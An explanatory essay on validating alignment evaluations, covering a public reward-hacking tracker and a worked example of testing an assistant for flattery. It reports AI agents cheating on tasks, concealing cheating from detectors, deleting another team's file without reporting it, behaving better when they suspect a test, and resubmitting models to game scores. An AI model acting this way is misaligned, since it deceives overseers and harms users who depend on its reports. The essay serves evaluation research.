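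Validating a test is in some ways harder with models than with people. Psychologists can draw a sample from a population of people, but it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, so a correlation across all of them rests on far fewer than 4,500 independent cases. New versions also appear every few months, and evidence that a test worked on one version may not apply to the next. Researchers can't fall back on models' self-reports, as they do when studying human emotions, because developers train models in how to describe themselves.

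### Ranking models by how often they cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks with a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Each of 20 models is scored by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of these scores, some from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

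| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker avoids some of the faults described above. It counts what agents do instead of relying on questions about their character. Its test scores also don't all reflect one general ability, since Google's newest models trail in this table but are among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers hide in documents or web pages. The figures are good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash takes forbidden shortcuts in these scenarios far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, and a company choosing an agent for similar work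 should consider that.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the result to higher-stakes settings. Faisal mentions Anthropic research that gives this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. But that research concerns what cheating in training can lead to, and does not show that a model that scores 4% is more trustworthy than one that scores 8%. For the table to rank models by honesty, all of the following would have to be true.

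1. The differences are larger than the uncertainty. The range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is doubtful. Each scenario also contributes up to four percentage points to a score. The whole gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario in which Fable's cheating rate was 83 points higher.

2. The agents cheated through dishonesty and not through carelessness or an unclear rule. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but also crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A careless but honest agent might do the same. Hoang's chess result suggests that clearer rules could change some of the scores.

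3. The tests catch cheating equally often in every model. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and builds tasks with planted shortcuts so that a program can record their use. Meta's HackBench asks models to find the exact cheating commands in 169 long logs. The best scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs and conceals half of them, while another cheats in 6% and conceals none. The first would score 5%, and would look more honest than the second.

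4. The order holds under other instructions. In Dreadnode's audit, the strictest warning against cheating cut the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but for four models a warning increased it. A customer whose standard instructions forbid shortcuts might therefore see a different ranking.

5. The order holds in other tasks. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios come from 11 environments, which is a small sample of the work that people give to agents. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that offer different shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Running the same models on both sets would show whether the rankings agree. Sühr and colleagues note that rankings tend to carry over between tests only when all the models have learned from the same data, and these models have not.

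6. The models behave the same way when they suspect a test. If the best models are also the best at recognising one, part of their lead may disappear in use.

7. Developers have not trained their models to avoid these particular shortcuts while leaving others alone. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from memorising them, but a developer can still practise on tasks of the same kind.

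8. Agents that cheat less are also more truthful in general. A model might never tamper with a scorer and still tell users that their business plans are brilliant. The tracker has a separate sycophancy test, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%, so Gray Swan could check across all the models that took both tests whether those that cheat less also flatter less.

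## Building an alignment evaluation that measures what it names

Evaluators can avoid many of these faults by checking a test in stages before anyone uses its scores to choose or train a model. Suppose a company runs an assistant that gives people feedback on their cover letters, business plans, code and personal decisions, and wants to test whether the assistant flatters them, meaning that it tells them what they want to hear. The company and its results are invented.

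How much evidence the company needs depends on what it wants to claim. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct. They ask whether a claim is about the criterion that was measured, a different criterion, or a construct.

| Claim about the assistant | What it concerns | Evidence it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out flaws in documents like the test documents when users hope for praise | The thing measured | Documents that cover the intended range, and the same result in other settings |
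| It leaves out flaws in customers' own documents | A different criterion | Test scores that predict what happens in use |
| It is prone to flattery | A construct | Agreement with other flattery tests, and separation from tests of other attributes |

The company can make its first claim after four steps. The second claim also needs step 7, and the third needs steps 5 and 6. Step 8 becomes necessary once developers train against the score.

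### Step 1: Define flattery

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate two tasks that machine-learning researchers often merge. The first is to turn a broad idea into an explicit definition with a list of observable signs. The second is to build the tools that detect those signs, such as scoring rules and instructions for graders. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, they choose the groups and list linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, before deciding who will count the patterns. The definition of stereotyping in two popular tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, was so broad that annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

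The everyday idea of flattery covers praise, agreement, comfort and silence about bad news. The company defines it more narrowly, as a shift in the assistant's judgement towards the one the user hopes for when the user has given no new reason for it. Each test document contains one serious flaw, such as a business plan that leaves out wages. The assistant reviews the document in two separate conversations. In one, the user simply asks for a review. In the other, the user adds that they have worked on the plan for two years and hope it is ready. As a sign of flattery, the company counts dropped flaws, meaning those the assistant names in the neutral review but omits from the other.

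The definition also determines which results would count as evidence against flattery. An assistant that misses the flaw both times may be careless or ignorant, and one that names it kindly both times is only being polite. If the assistant also becomes more positive about a rival's plan that the user hopes is bad, it is probably responding to emotion in general, because a flatterer would find more fault with that plan. The comparison still misses an assistant that praises everything, even when nobody hopes for praise, because it never names flaws that it could later omit. The company therefore also reports how many flaws the assistant names in the neutral reviews.

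This step takes a few days of discussion, and people without technical training can take part. In the example from Wallach and colleagues, people with disabilities might point out that the list of demeaning patterns omits calling them "inspirational". The company could show its definition to customers and business advisers. If two of them apply it to the same reply and disagree, the definition needs more work. Some disagreements will remain, such as whether going easy on a recently bereaved user counts as flattery.

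### Predicting how flattery relates to other attributes

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends writing down how a construct should relate to other variables before building any test. The company might predict that models that leave out flaws also abandon correct answers when users object, that flattery is largely unrelated to general capability, and that training on thumbs-up ratings increases flattery.

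Freiesleben prefers such networks to the two main alternatives. Borsboom's causal account requires that a model really have the attribute, but research on models' internals has so far mostly isolated narrow concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Kane's account explains how to defend a conclusion but gives little help in working out what a construct like reasoning is. Borsboom had objected that few psychological terms can be defined by their relations with other attributes. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks were sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily give one model many more tests.

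The reply is convincing about the amount of data but less convincing about the theory. For reasoning, Freiesleben can start from a theory of human abilities that psychologists have tested for decades. The company has no comparable theory of flattery in language models, so its network is a short list of guesses. The guesses are still useful because the company can't quietly change them after seeing the scores.

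### What to borrow from human testing

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should look for the ways in which models actually differ from one another, rather than give them questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, though a questionnaire would be quicker. Anxiety may turn out to be meaningless for a model, while some attribute that makes no sense for people may matter a great deal.

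Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) take what sounds like the opposite view in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*. But they mainly want to borrow statistical methods. One of these, item response theory, estimates the chance that a test-taker with ability θ gets an item right:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing the answer, and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a is negative, better test-takers do worse, which often means the answer key is wrong. The method can also shorten a test, which is useful because running one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can cost $10,000. Researchers have estimated models' scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, from 100 well-chosen questions.

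The two positions therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) had already proposed using psychometric principles to build new tests for AI, and Wallach and colleagues also warn against simply reusing human tests. The two sides still disagree about whether items work the same way for every model. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 on chemistry, so extra legal training could raise a model's average without making it more intelligent. Similarly, a developer might train a model to be frank only about business plans, and a shortened flattery test based on older models could then misjudge it. The company can safely use item response theory to find faulty items, but should give each new model the full test.

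### Step 2: Sample situations from intended use

The company cannot test every kind of conversation. Zhuang and colleagues calculate that testing a medical assistant on up to three of 20 diseases at once, five age groups and ten levels of difficulty would mean covering 67,500 combinations. The company therefore samples from real requests, with users' consent.

If the company sampled 400 requests in proportion to use, only 20 would concern personal decisions, where flattery may do the most harm. If the assistant dropped eight of 20 flaws, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The company instead tests 100 flaws of each kind, all of which the assistant named in a neutral review.

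| Kind of request | Share of real use | Flaws dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 60% | 10% |
| Business plans | 25% | 20% |
| Code | 10% | 5% |
| Personal decisions | 5% | 40% |

Weighted by use, the assistant drops 13.5% of flaws. The company should publish the 40% as well, because the average hides it.

Writing and checking 400 flaws at half an hour each takes 200 hours of expert time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a quick way to catch bad tests. For each candidate test, they read about 25 items and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that the responses showed the intended behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the task. They also excluded tests on which the untrained model scored below 5%, because it might lack the ability the test requires.

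If customers say that the test requests look nothing like theirs, the sample has failed. Even a good sample goes out of date, for instance when a new feature attracts students who want help with essays.

### Step 3: Check the graders

The company has two people independently judge whether each of 200 replies to hopeful users names the flaw. It first removes the users' messages so that the graders don't know what anyone hoped for. At three minutes a reply, this takes the two graders a total of 20 hours. The hard cases are vague replies such as "you may want to revisit your costs" when the missing item is wages. If the graders often disagree about these, the instructions need more examples and counterexamples. Wallach and colleagues recommend small pilot studies to find such problems early.

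An AI grader can take over once the company knows how often it is wrong. Suppose people find that 40 of the 200 replies omit the flaw. The AI grader detects 26 of the 40 omissions and wrongly reports an omission in 4 of the other 160 replies. It agrees with people on 91% of replies, yet it misses more than a third of the omissions and reports a rate of 15% when the true rate is 20%. The company can correct for this:

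true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (.15 − .025) / (.65 − .025) = .20

The correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same. A new version of the assistant may phrase its criticism more softly, which may change how often the grader misses omissions, so people have to grade a fresh sample for each version. Disagreements with a second AI grader from another developer can show which replies need a human opinion, but the two graders may agree because they make the same mistake.

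### Step 4: Change wording that shouldn't matter

Language models can change their answers because of a spelling mistake or a synonym, and sometimes even when the prompt is identical. The company first measures this random variation by running the neutral review twice. If 5% of the flaws named in the first review are missing from the second, only 8.5 of the 13.5 percentage points reflect the user's hopes.

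The next step is to check whether something else in the hopeful message causes the effect. That message is longer than the neutral one, and the extra length might distract the assistant, so the neutral message needs filler to make it equally long, such as a remark about the template the user chose.

The company then words the hope in five ways. Suppose that, after the company subtracts random variation, the assistant drops 1%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 17% of flaws. The average is still a little over 8%, but a test with only one wording could have found almost no flattery or twice the average. When the company compares two assistants, it should use the same five wordings for both and avoid declaring a winner if the order depends on the wording.

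The test uses two neutral reviews and five hopeful ones for each of the 400 flaws, so it needs 2,800 replies, which cost little compared with the experts' time. The company still can't know how the assistant would respond to wordings nobody thought to try.

### Step 5: Test models that are known to flatter

A known-groups test checks whether a measure separates cases that have a property from cases that lack it. Wallach and colleagues list a broader version, hypothesis validity, which checks whether the scores confirm what people already know about the concept. With language models, evaluators can create the groups themselves. The company gives several copies of its assistant different extra training and runs two tests on each copy. One is its own dropped-flaws test. The other is a rival test it is thinking of buying, in which users state a wrong answer to an exam question and the score is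 how often the assistant accepts it.

| Copy of the assistant | Flaws dropped | Mistaken beliefs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 8% | 20% |
| Trained to please | 41% | 52% |
| Trained to keep its verdict | 2% | 9% |
| Trained only to use warmer words | 9% | 21% |
| Trained to forget school science | 8% | 43% |
| Trained to criticise everything | 1% | 6% |

Both tests distinguish the copy trained to please from the copy trained to keep its verdict, and neither counts warm wording as flattery. But the rival test also gives a bad score to the copy that has lost its science knowledge, which accepts wrong answers because it can no longer identify the right ones.

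The last row shows a fault in both tests. The copy that criticises everything gets the best scores, although its feedback is useless. The company has to add documents without serious flaws and count how often the assistant invents one. The rival test needs to include users who state correct answers.

The training examples must differ from the test. If the company trained a copy to praise weak business plans and then tested it on weak business plans, a good result would show little more than that the training worked. Instead, it could train the copy to flatter people about their poems and photographs, and have people who don't know the scores confirm that the copy flatters. It should also train copies on mixtures in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples are flattering. If only the copy trained on the most flattery gets a worse score, the test will miss milder flattery.

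Training copies of a small model to flatter takes little compute. Chen and colleagues limited each of their training runs to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. An outside evaluator who can't train a company's model has to instruct it to flatter, which is a weaker check because the model may be role-playing. Even trained copies may be misleading, because flattery that develops gradually from thumbs-up ratings may look different from flattery trained in deliberately.

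### Step 6: Compare flattery with other attributes

The trained copies were made to differ greatly in flattery, but models on the market may differ much more in general capability, and that difference can dominate the scores. The company runs the flattery tests and a test of general capability on 40 models. A higher score on the flattery tests means less flattery.

| | Dropped flaws | Mistaken beliefs | General capability |
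|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped flaws | – | .25 | .30 |
| Mistaken beliefs | .25 | – | .75 |

The mistaken-beliefs test shares 56% of its variation with general capability (.75 squared) and only 6% with the other flattery test. Among these models, it mostly measures capability. Even the weak agreement between the flattery tests is largely due to capability, as a partial correlation shows by removing the part that both share with it:

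(.25 − .30 × .75) / √((1 − .30²) × (1 − .75²)) = .04

Unreliable scores could also produce a low correlation. But if the two tests had reliabilities of .85 and .90, correcting for random error would raise the correlation only from .25 to .29.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, builds a fuller statistical model for this problem. In the model, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network, a common measure of its size) influences several underlying capabilities, which in turn influence the test scores. Each test also has its own measurement error. Kearns fitted the model to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it fell to .48 after Kearns removed what size could predict. A standard analysis that ignored size attributed 72% of the variation the tasks shared to one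 dominant factor. In Kearns's model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mainly a stand-in for size. That may be right, but the factor also split up in a version that left out size and just let scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, so much of the change seems to come from the curve. Kearns's model also had a smaller average error than a rival method when predicting results on new tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the 19 tasks was a safety test, and companies often don't publish the size of their models. An evaluator can still use Kearns's central idea by including capability and measurement error in the analysis, then checking whether scores on the flattery tests still correlate.

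If they don't, at least one of the company's predictions was wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, and the results from the trained copies are a specific reason to suspect the mistaken-beliefs test. But flattery may also be more than one attribute, because praising people's work and giving in on facts could have different causes. Chen and colleagues found that the same training changed scores on two sycophancy tests by very different amounts. With one restricted kind of training, their best model closed 37% of the gap to a perfect score on a test of feedback, but only 1% on a test of social sycophancy. Without the restriction, the figures were 68% and 33%. The second test may just be harder. To investigate, the company can train a copy to give in on facts and check whether it also starts to leave out flaws. If it doesn't, the two behaviours need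 separate names and scores.

Running the tests on 40 models costs far less than writing them, but 40 is a small sample. The true value behind the .25 could plausibly be anywhere from −.07 to .52, and that range should be wider if many of the models are variants of one another. The .75 is more certain, with a range of .57 to .86.

### Step 7: Predict what happens in real use

Before releasing a new version, the company writes down what its test predicts, for example that the old version will leave out 8% of flaws for hopeful customers and the new one 3%. It then gives each version to a random half of its users.

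Customers' documents don't come with known flaws, so experts would have to find many of them to compare the two versions directly. If the old version fails to mention 30% of serious flaws in these documents and the new one 25%, the company would need about 1,250 flaws per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Replaying real conversations is cheaper. The company takes 1,000 requests in which consenting users expressed a hope, deletes the hopeful words and resubmits the requests to the same version of the assistant. Experts read only the pairs of replies in which one mentions a problem that the other omits. If there are 150 such pairs and each takes 20 minutes, the experts need 50 hours. The company also has to replay some requests unchanged to subtract random variation, as in step 4.

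If the test predicted 8% and the replays show 20%, the test has missed something about real conversations, or the assistant recognised the test and behaved better. If the new version leaves out as many flaws as the old one, the lower test score has not helped customers. The company would have to withdraw its second claim, though it could still truthfully report the result on its test documents.

Replays work poorly when a user's hopes emerge gradually over a long conversation, because there is no single sentence to delete. Rare events are also easy to miss. If reviewers find no case of dangerous flattery in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million conversations.

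### Step 8: Keep some measures out of training

Once developers train the assistant to do well on the flattery test, the score may rise without the assistant becoming more honest. They need at least one other measure that they never train on, with different writers, situations and graders.

Chen and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on whether gains carry over to such measures. They gave AI agents the job of alignment researchers. Teams of five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten failures in a small open model, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap to perfection that training had closed:

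share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from .60 to .70 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed 25% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, and the best for sycophancy closed about 26%.

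The gains mostly held on measures the agents had not trained on. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers also used Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour from another and a judge scores the conversation. The selected methods outperformed the untrained model on this test for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

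Using several benchmarks was important. When one team trained against a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), it closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related tests the team had not seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, one benchmark rewarded models for refusing too much. Methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 80% of the gap on it, compared with 29% for methods that passed. The flattery test had the same fault, since it favoured an assistant that criticises everything.

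Further training against the benchmarks also brought smaller returns in the audits. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different points in the ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's rank on the training benchmarks | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
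| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked methods did not measurably outperform the middle-ranked ones on deception, and did only a little better on prompt injection. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimizing for the benchmarks may bring no further gains, that small models may already be near their limit, or that progress may continue too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, a method that beat the original winner on the training benchmarks did worse than it in the audit, and only slightly better than no training.

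The unseen benchmarks varied in how independent they were of the training benchmarks. For sycophancy, the researchers used a different dataset in which the user objects over several rounds. For power-seeking, they used other games from one of the benchmarks the agents had trained on. They also used the unseen benchmarks to choose which leading methods to audit and to try on larger models, so the audit was the only measure of those methods that hadn't influenced a choice. In another experiment, agents trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 directly against Petri. It scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%, but that result can't show whether the gains extend beyond Petri.

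The training also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the researchers' check because, with only 200 test items, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The company should also check that a less flattering assistant still does what users ask.

Checking a private test score too often makes it less reliable, even if nobody sees the questions. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. An honest developer can make a similar mistake by testing many versions and keeping the one that scores highest. If 50 versions are equally good and random error has a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about 4.5 points above the average.

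The company could therefore keep three measures. Its developers would train against the first, use the second to choose between versions, and use the third only once for each planned release. If flattery falls from 8% to 2% on the first measure but stays at 8% on the third, the assistant has learned to do well on the first measure rather than to flatter less. The extra measures might double the cost of steps 2 and 3. If the company changes the assistant after a bad result on the third measure and tests it again, that measure has started to guide development, and the company needs a new one.

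Measures not used in training can still share a mistake with those that were. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident. Chen and colleagues consider their task safer because fixed benchmarks and audits decide which methods work, but this makes the quality of those measures more important. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the main audits, so any deception or flattery it fails to recognise could be missing from both the test situations and the scores. The company can reduce this risk by having people write some of the final test and grade a sample of the replies.
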